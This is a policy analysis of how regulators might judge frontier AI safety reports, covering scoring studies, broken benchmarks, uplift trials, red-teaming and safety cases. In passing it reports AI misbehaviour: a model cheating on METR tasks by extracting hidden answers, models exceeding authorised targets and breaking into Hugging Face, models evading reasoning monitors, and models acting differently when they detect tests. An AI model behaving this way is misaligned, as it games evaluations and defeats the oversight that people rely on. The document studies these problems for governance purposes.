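Other reviewers have compared many companies using public documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%.

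The researchers, all from SaferAI, derived the criteria from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk, which drew on nuclear power, aviation and banking. They gave four areas equal weight, and weighted the criteria within each area by how important they thought they were. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the company didn't mention it, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

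| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitments of all twelve companies. It would reach 75% in governance, so most companies could improve greatly by copying what their competitors already do. In risk analysis it would reach only 28%, which suggests either that nobody knows how to do this work well yet or that no company has been willing to commit to it. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

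Stelling and colleagues measured whether a company had written down certain commitments, without checking whether it kept them or whether the methods were any good. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, even though it had promised in its framework to share test results. Anthropic's overall score of 34%, four times Cohere's, therefore doesn't show how safe its models are, either on their own or compared with Cohere's.

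Larkfield could score well by promising independent audits and detailed risk models while still relying on a 24-person trial, whereas a competitor that ran an excellent trial but published a vague framework would score badly. The scores are more useful for predicting which frameworks an attorney general could enforce most easily.

The study is also partly out of date, because it assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%.

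### Do the reviewers agree?

The published rankings differ on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues gave them almost the same score, 21% for Meta and 20% for DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, also gave DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, also placed DeepMind above Meta in the edition that Stelling and colleagues compared with their own results.

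Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. The AI Safety Index covered 33 indicators in six areas, including safety practices that don't appear in a framework. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks, and Meta's made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Because the rankings measure different things, they could all be accurate, but a regulator couldn't average them to find out whether a particular safety report was adequate.

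The scoring study shows little about whether individual experts would agree. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the results, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it also removed the best evidence of how much the reviewers had differed. The team accepts that reasonable people could disagree about whether a commitment deserves 25% or 50%, and published its reasons for all 780 scores so readers can check them.

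A better test would be to have several people review the same safety argument separately and compare their findings before they talk to each other. The first stage of the DeepMind review came close to this. The six reviewers read the case independently and saw clearly that it was incomplete. The number of specific problems each reviewer noticed depended strongly on their experience with AI, model testing and safety work. Their combined list already contained many of the faults that they later spent weeks working out in detail.

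That result suggests that experts may agree that a case is incomplete more easily than they agree on why, and that a regulator should be careful about relying on one reader. But this wasn't a controlled experiment. The six had just studied the same method together, they were looking for faults, and they published no figures on how much their lists overlapped.

The reviewers were also unwilling to put numbers on the strength of the evidence. Each could, in principle, have estimated how much more likely the test results were if the model lacked a dangerous ability than if it had one. The two people who tried this found that it helped their thinking but considered the estimates too subjective to report in the paper.

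METR and the DeepMind reviewers worked on different models but shared some concerns. Both doubted that good behaviour in a test could prove a model safe in real use, and both wanted the developer to be clearer about which evidence the conclusion depended on. This is some evidence of a shared view in the field, though the field is small. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, for instance, co-wrote the framework study, helped conceive the DeepMind review and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the funding behind tests cited in system cards and found that some reviewers also have financial ties to developers.

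The two groups differ most over what a review should decide. METR asked whether Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, and was willing to use evidence from outside the report. The DeepMind reviewers asked whether the safety case itself justified the conclusion, and would not accept the remaining risk while important doubts were unresolved. A developer that submits an inadequate report can still be right about its model by METR's standard, but by the DeepMind reviewers' standard it is not yet justified in proceeding.

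After reading Anthropic's automated-research report, an official who followed METR's overall judgement could have let Anthropic continue using Opus 4.6, while an official who looked only at the report could have sent it back. The two could have agreed on all the facts, so a law that asks experts whether a report is "adequate" needs to specify which of these judgements they should make.

### Do companies act on the findings?

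The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and three colleagues, November 2026) looked for public evidence that developers respond to outside reviewers. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings from them.

Of these, 211 were negative results about a specific model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. The researchers classified 179 as significant risks. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Such a response could be changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.

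Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of problems that the study counts as having no response. The study would count a response as missing if a developer fixed a vulnerability without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or announced the fix without crediting the people who found the problem. Correcting a sentence in a safety report might not count as a response either, so Anthropic's revisions after METR's reviews are compatible with the study's results.

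Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 negative findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those in industries such as food, medicine and transport.

OpenAI's proposal that developers publish CAISI's findings and their own responses would be a modest version of this. If Larkfield had to publish an outside reviewer's criticism of its 24-person trial along with its response, it could still refuse to run a larger trial, but the public would know that it had refused and why.

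## Which safety methods are settled enough to judge a report by?

No method used in safety reports can yet prove that a frontier model is safe. Researchers agree more about what these methods fail to show than about how to use them well. A reviewer can therefore call many overconfident conclusions errors, but can rarely insist that a developer should have used a particular test.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through each stage of risk management and labels the unsolved problems by type. It attributes several of the most basic problems to a lack of consensus, including how to design capability tests that stay valid as models improve and how to infer real-world effects from their results. Its 29 authors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

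### Capability benchmarks

A capability benchmark, such as the 200 biology questions used by the invented developer Larkfield, measures how well a model does a fixed set of tasks under test conditions. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this measure of ability can't express risk by itself. Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, the tools the model has and the number of attempts it gets. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability.

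Benchmarks can also become unreliable quickly. From August 2024, AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified to test whether models could fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including many tests that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so the models had evidently seen some of the material in training. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

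OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The company's AI-assisted review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a group of software engineers flagged 249. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others accepted incomplete fixes.

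By then the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the top model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark, and those passes are poor evidence of skill. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

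In May 2026 a reviewer might have criticised a developer for leaving SWE-bench Pro out of its report, and by August could have criticised one for relying on it. When recommendations can change this fast, it is hard to call leaving out any particular benchmark an error. But a developer is plainly wrong to cite a benchmark without mentioning its known faults, or to treat a low score as the upper limit of what its model can do.

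### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with sound tasks, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

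| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, which is a good reason to score the attempt as a failure. But breaking into a test environment takes skill, which a reviewer worried about cyberattacks would want to count. Leaving the attempts out avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

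The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them could have depended on the scoring rule. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

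A reviewer could not call any of these scoring rules a plain error, but publishing only the 11.3-hour figure without mentioning the cheating would be one.

### The novice biology trial

Researchers broadly accept the basic design of an uplift trial, which compares people randomly assigned to work with or without the model. They disagree about how much help is enough to matter and what a small trial can rule out.

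The largest public trial of laboratory work so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard this is. In the summer of 2025, the researchers brought 153 people with little laboratory experience into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

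The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

A developer could find it reassuring that the AI group did no better, even with access to several companies' best models without safety classifiers. A later analysis pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so an effect much larger than two and a half times looks unlikely.

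A critic could call the same trial inconclusive, because only nine people succeeded. The trial was big enough for the success rates the researchers had planned for, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the pooled analysis gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little on a typical task.

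Some of the results depend on whom the researchers count. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the whole AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. A company could cite the first comparison to make the AI's effect look smaller, while a critic could cite the second. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which limits this kind of selective reporting.

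The trial is fairly good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't greatly improve novices' chances, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. A report that cited it as proof of "no uplift" would be plainly wrong, and more so if the report concerned a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. They also note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices, so whether a doubling would be alarming is still disputed.

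Few reviewers would fault a developer just for not running such a trial, since this one took eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. But a developer that hasn't run one has little basis for a precise claim about how much its model helps novices. The models in the trial had done well on biology benchmarks but gave novices only modest help, so benchmarks may overstate the danger as well as understate it.

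### Red-teaming of safeguards

Red-teamers who get past a model's safeguards prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that the result depends on the testers' skill and creativity, that nobody can try every possible input, and that real users may behave differently from testers. She was writing about an early version of Anthropic's framework, but these limits apply to any search for weaknesses.

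Measurement is more contentious. Developers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out a harmful answer. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chouldechova and colleagues, which found that comparisons of these rates often rest on measurements that are invalid or not comparable. How researchers measured success often explained the differences in reported rates better than the quality of the attacks did.

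Another experiment shows how much the scoring method can matter. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether framings such as "this is a real situation" changed how willing 35 openly available models were to comply with harmful requests. Of their 140 comparisons, one was statistically significant when they scored the answers by searching for keywords, and 21 were when an AI model judged the answers.

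If a developer relies on safeguards to reduce a risk but hasn't had anyone attack them, a reviewer can call that a plain error. It is also an error to present a failed attack as proof that the safeguards are secure. People can still disagree about how serious a successful attack is, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

### Tests of dispositions

Some tests measure how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model, never did.

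This may be a big improvement, but evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, makes it hard to tell. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can tell tests from real use and adjust their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Suppose Larkfield gives its model ten chances to break a rule, and the model behaves well every time. A badly disposed model that couldn't recognise tests might break the rule 40% of the time, so it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing all ten. A clean record would be strong evidence that Larkfield's model wasn't like that. Now suppose the bad model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing each test rises to 96%, and its chance of passing all ten to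 about 66%. Larkfield would see a clean record from a good model and would probably see one from a bad model too, so the record would tell it very little. (These numbers are invented and treat the ten tests as independent.)

The danger exists even if the model has no secret plan, because it may simply have learned to be more cautious when a prompt looks like a safety test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave 55 harmful prompts to the open model Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, and read its written reasoning. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it wrote only that the user might be testing its limits.

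Those figures overstate the effect of awareness alone. The more obviously harmful prompts may have provoked both suspicion and refusal, and the researchers chose the prompts because they often made the model mention tests. When they gave each prompt equal weight, the gap between no awareness and suspicion of a safety test shrank from 45 points to 35.

Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect. Results differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. But the paper's results and discussion sections give opposite directions for this effect, so it only weakly supports any particular correction to a test score.

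Other research suggests that models' awareness of being tested is common but hard to measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a simple classifier that could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activity of six open models. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but they might not act on it.

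Nayan and colleagues asked 37 open models to identify which conversations were tests, and 24 did better than chance. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test conversation above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On another set of prompts, which separated a test's purpose from its usual format, the best score fell to 0.622. Some of the models had apparently learned what a benchmark looks like but understood little about a prompt's purpose.

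The models didn't always behave better when they thought someone was grading them. Telling them a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 percentage points, but telling them the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. The different measures of awareness were mostly unrelated, and Nayan and colleagues conclude that no single awareness score can show how safe a model will be in use. A regulator therefore can't correct a test result by subtracting a standard amount for awareness.

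GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's drop from 48% to zero is equally consistent with learning to avoid detection and with a real improvement. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research had found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model was reasoning at high effort.

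OpenAI has accepted part of the point. Six days after Astra's release, it added a statement to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A reviewer can now fairly call it a plain error to infer good behaviour in use from clean tests without discussing evaluation awareness. Researchers haven't agreed how to decide how much weight such tests should still carry.

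### Monitoring of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use automated monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. Such monitoring is one of the few ways to catch a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI staff and others called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. A developer can undermine it, for instance by penalising suspicious thoughts during training, which may teach the model to leave them out. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this.

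The method may already be getting weaker. Astra's system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning could be monitored. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when researchers had instructed them to. The company had seen no evidence of models hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and its tests suggested that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

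Developers could monitor a model's actions instead of its written reasoning. Forkast reported that monitors looking only at actions caught more with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. But such monitors may detect a problem only once the model has begun to act, whereas written reasoning can sometimes reveal it earlier.

A report that doesn't include monitoring of the model's written reasoning isn't plainly defective, because the developer might use other controls, and some models don't write out useful reasoning. A developer would be wrong to claim that a model has no harmful aims just because none appear in its reasoning, especially when the developer's own tests have shown that the model can evade the monitor.

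### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case is meant to combine all this evidence into one argument. Buhl and colleagues recommend the format partly because of its record in older industries. Clymer and colleagues, in another founding paper on AI safety cases, also point to its use in six British industries.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, three researchers at the University of York, think AI companies have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they say that engineers traditionally begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI companies mostly argue, just before release, that tests have found nothing wrong. The researchers write that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

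On this view, a proper safety case for Larkfield would start before training. Larkfield might explain which biology papers it left out of the training data, why it chose a particular design, and who had the authority to stop the project. Its three tests would be only one part of the argument.

Feakins and colleagues also found faults in how AI researchers build their arguments. In one example, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. They object to proposals that would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, because the format's main attraction is that each case can fit its own system. They argue that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust safety cases in AI unless AI developers adopt the established techniques.

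The AI papers contain part of a reply. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions but said developers could adapt their approach to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. A regulator deciding on a release also needs a document about that release. Advocates could add that an aircraft engineer can usually predict what a design change will do, while an AI developer often can't tell how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

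This reply is partly persuasive, but a developer should still explain the training decisions it made. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new and will need new techniques. However, they complain that the existing papers contain little about steps developers could already take, such as changing training methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

Other critics doubt the safety case format. Feakins and colleagues summarise two such criticisms. Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that evaluators could stop testing once they had confirmed one convincing case. Feakins and colleagues answer that this misreads British military practice, in which safety work continues until the equipment is retired. But they share the fear of "paper safety",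 where people fill in a safety case only to approve a decision already made.

Specialists disagree about what a good AI safety case looks like, so a reviewer can't call the lack of a safety case a clear error where the law doesn't require one. But both Buhl and colleagues and their critics at York would fault a report that lists test scores and then declares the model safe.

### Could someone else repeat the test?

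Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if outsiders could repeat the developers' work. Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. A developer may publish a score but withhold the prompts and scoring instructions. Developers almost never publish the full protocol for weapons red-teaming or the reasons for the threshold they used.

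They propose that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, require each paper to include an inventory of its safety claims. For each claim, the paper's authors would state its scope, list the material needed to check it, and choose one of three levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the authors share | How much the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, data or substitutes for it, and scoring rules, so that others can repeat the test | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
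| Controlled | The sensitive material, privately, with a confidential panel or approved auditors; a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background; not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

The task in Larkfield's 24-person trial was harmless, so Larkfield could publish the anonymous results and marking scheme. It could show its more sensitive red-team questions to a panel. If it refused to show them to anyone, it could mention the red-team exercise in its paper but couldn't use it to argue that the model was safe to release.

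These rules would be useful, but they apply only to conference papers. They wouldn't affect a company that publishes a system card on its own website unless a regulator adopted them. The EU's AI Office could probably do so most easily, since its Code of Practice already expects tests to be reproducible.

Reproducing a test result also doesn't show that the test was good. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, says it checked its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4. OpenAI later estimated that about three in ten tasks in the benchmark they both used were broken.

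### Agreed, disputed and unknown

The named sources support each claim listed under "agreed", and no other researcher discussed here disputes it. The label is not based on a survey of the field.

| Status | Claim or question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Red-teaming that finds no weakness doesn't prove there is none | Kasirzadeh |
| Agreed | Some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour | AAP, on the International AI Safety Report |
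| Agreed | A benchmark score measures ability and doesn't by itself express risk | Ziosi and colleagues |
| Agreed | Models may have seen the answers to a public benchmark in training | OpenAI |
| Disputed | How much extra success by novices counts as meaningful uplift | Hong and colleagues |
| Disputed | Whether an AI safety case can concentrate on the release decision | Feakins and colleagues |
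| Disputed | Which protocols outside assessors should follow, and how much access they need | Ziosi and colleagues |
| Unknown | How long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete without cheating | METR |
| Unknown | How much models newer than those of mid-2025 help novices in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues, whose trial used mid-2025 models |
| Unknown | How well a model's behaviour in safety tests predicts its behaviour in use | Nayan and colleagues |
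| Unknown | How well many safeguards work over long periods of real use | Ziosi and colleagues |

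## What would count as scientific consensus on AI safety, and who would be asked?

A regulator can use scientific consensus against a safety report only if researchers agree, for good reasons, on a claim about that report's evidence. The main international assessments of AI risk are rarely that specific. They support general objections, such as that passing a safety test doesn't prove a model safe, but they don't settle how large a trial has to be.

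The answer also depends on whom the regulator asks. Machine-learning researchers, safety engineers and biologists know different things and judge arguments by different standards. Many of the best-informed people work for developers, and many of the others need the developers' permission to test a model properly.

### When agreement is evidence

Researchers may agree because they have found something out, or because they share a bias or a source of funding. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that someone who can't check a claim may reasonably accept it because experts agree on it, if knowledge is the best explanation for their agreement. He gives three conditions under which it is, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

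- The experts share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they really are agreeing on the same thing.
- Different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts haven't ignored or suppressed evidence against it.
- The experts are socially diverse, which includes having different financial ties.

Miller doesn't require unanimity for a consensus. If each of 100 people is 95% likely to accept a claim, there is only about a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but about a 97% chance that more than 90 do. There is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, even though a few scientists deny it.

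A headcount isn't enough, because it doesn't show how people reached their views. Suppose eleven reviewers judge a safety report independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if ten of them copy the eleventh, the vote will be unanimous and right only 70% of the time. Miller discusses a similar point by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compares such a group to the followers of a guru. But Miller doesn't think experts have to work in isolation, since they can correct each other's mistakes by arguing.

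Even a varied group can be wrong for a long time. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors and scientists believed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. Drug companies also had little reason to promote a one-time cure with antibiotics when they could sell antacids for years. These separate influences all favoured the same wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize.

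Experts sometimes hide their disagreements. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on radiation despite major differences over safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. An official who read only the report would have thought the question was more settled than it was.

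Vague words can have the same effect. Nearly every specialist might sign a statement that AI models must not give novices "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon. But one signatory might mean a 10% improvement and another a doubling, so the statement wouldn't help a regulator decide whether Larkfield, the invented developer, had tested its model well enough.

If instead fifty biologists read Larkfield's 24-person trial and all agreed that the model is harmless, their agreement would still rest on a single small trial. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if a university had run a larger trial, outside red-teamers had tested the model without its safeguards, and scientists inside and outside the industry had accepted the results after trying to find fault with them.

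### Ways to measure agreement

In a literature count, researchers sort published papers by the position they take and count each group. The best-known example is *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013), which sorted 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans are causing global warming, and about 97% of the rest agreed that humans are.

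A literature count suits a question that thousands of papers have addressed over several decades. Papers about a particular AI model appear late, if at all, and a company can leave its unsuccessful tests unpublished. A lack of published dispute is also hard to interpret. Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may list few open problems in an area because researchers don't yet understand it well enough to identify them. A literature count could make such an area look settled.

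Surveys are a quicker way to gauge expert agreement. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do to 92 experts in companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits and use red-teaming.

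That was striking agreement in 2023, when developers did most of this voluntarily, if at all. But the experts agreed only that developers should do these things, so Larkfield could red-team badly and still be doing what nearly all of the 51 experts said it should. The researchers also chose whom to invite, so the percentages describe a selected group.

In a larger survey, the answers depended heavily on how questions were worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, though the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Depending on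 the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Structured elicitation lets people reconsider their answers. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) used a version of the Delphi method for *DECIDE-AI*, a guideline on reporting early clinical studies of AI tools for doctors. The first round had 123 participants and the second had 138, and 16 people then met to settle the text. They agreed on 17 AI-specific items that every such study should report.

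A similar exercise could produce a minimum standard for novice biology trials, which would be more useful to a regulator than another survey about whether to hold them. But its organisers would still choose the participants and the questions. Participants may also move towards the middle because they are tired of arguing, and the final figures would look the same as if they had been persuaded.

Disagreements about AI risk sometimes persist after long discussion. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions alone, then argued in teams and revised them. After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, roughly eight times the 0.38% given by the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions.

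The last method is for experts to negotiate a joint assessment of the research. They can explain the evidence at length and drop claims that don't survive criticism. But they have to find wording that everyone will accept, and the geneticists of 1956 used such wording to hide their differences. Governments may also want a say, as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary of each major report line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

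### Three assessments a regulator might cite

World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for the first International AI Safety Report to provide an evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

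Governments' nominees and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could comment on the International AI Safety Report, but its writers decided what to change, so it isn't a negotiated text in the IPCC's sense. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, had ultimate responsibility. According to the disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including Bengio. This arrangement makes it hard for a government or a company to block a finding, but it also means that an expert could have objected strongly to a paragraph without readers knowing.

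Some of the findings bear on safety reports. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. They also warn that evaluation awareness could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. An official could cite these findings against a developer that treated a clean test as proof of safety, but not to show that 24 participants were too few or that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

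The assessment also ages quickly. The people who wrote it argued after an interim update in October 2025 that the field was moving too fast for one annual report, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). An official reviewing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would have been citing a text written before the model existed.

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. They publish an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and can add briefs on particular subjects. They wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in the three months after their first meeting, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

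The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but it doesn't say who disagreed about what. The disclaimer describes the content as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The panel is more open about what it doesn't know, and lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. One is the misuse of biology and chemistry by people outside governments. The panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

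That passage could help a regulator challenge Larkfield. If 40 experts from around the world consider the size of this risk unknown, a company that claims "no significant help" needs strong evidence of its own. The panel also insists that evaluators test the deployed system, including its tools and users, not just the model. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case made much the same complaint. But the panel doesn't specify how to run such a test or what result would be good enough.

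In September 2026 the panel became much more specific, publishing a brief on the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. The panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. It separated its findings about the incident from possible future dangers and didn't predict a severe loss of control.

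So an international panel can examine one company's conduct within about two months. But that panel was explaining an accident that had already happened, and it had outside investigations to draw on. A regulator usually has to judge a safety report before anything has gone wrong, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

The third document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They set out to agree on which technical problems deserve research, and grouped them under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The document concentrates on areas of broad agreement, so it contains little about minority views. It is the least useful of the three for judging a company. Experts who put better capability tests on a research agenda presumably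 think the present tests need work, but that doesn't mean that any particular test is inadequate.

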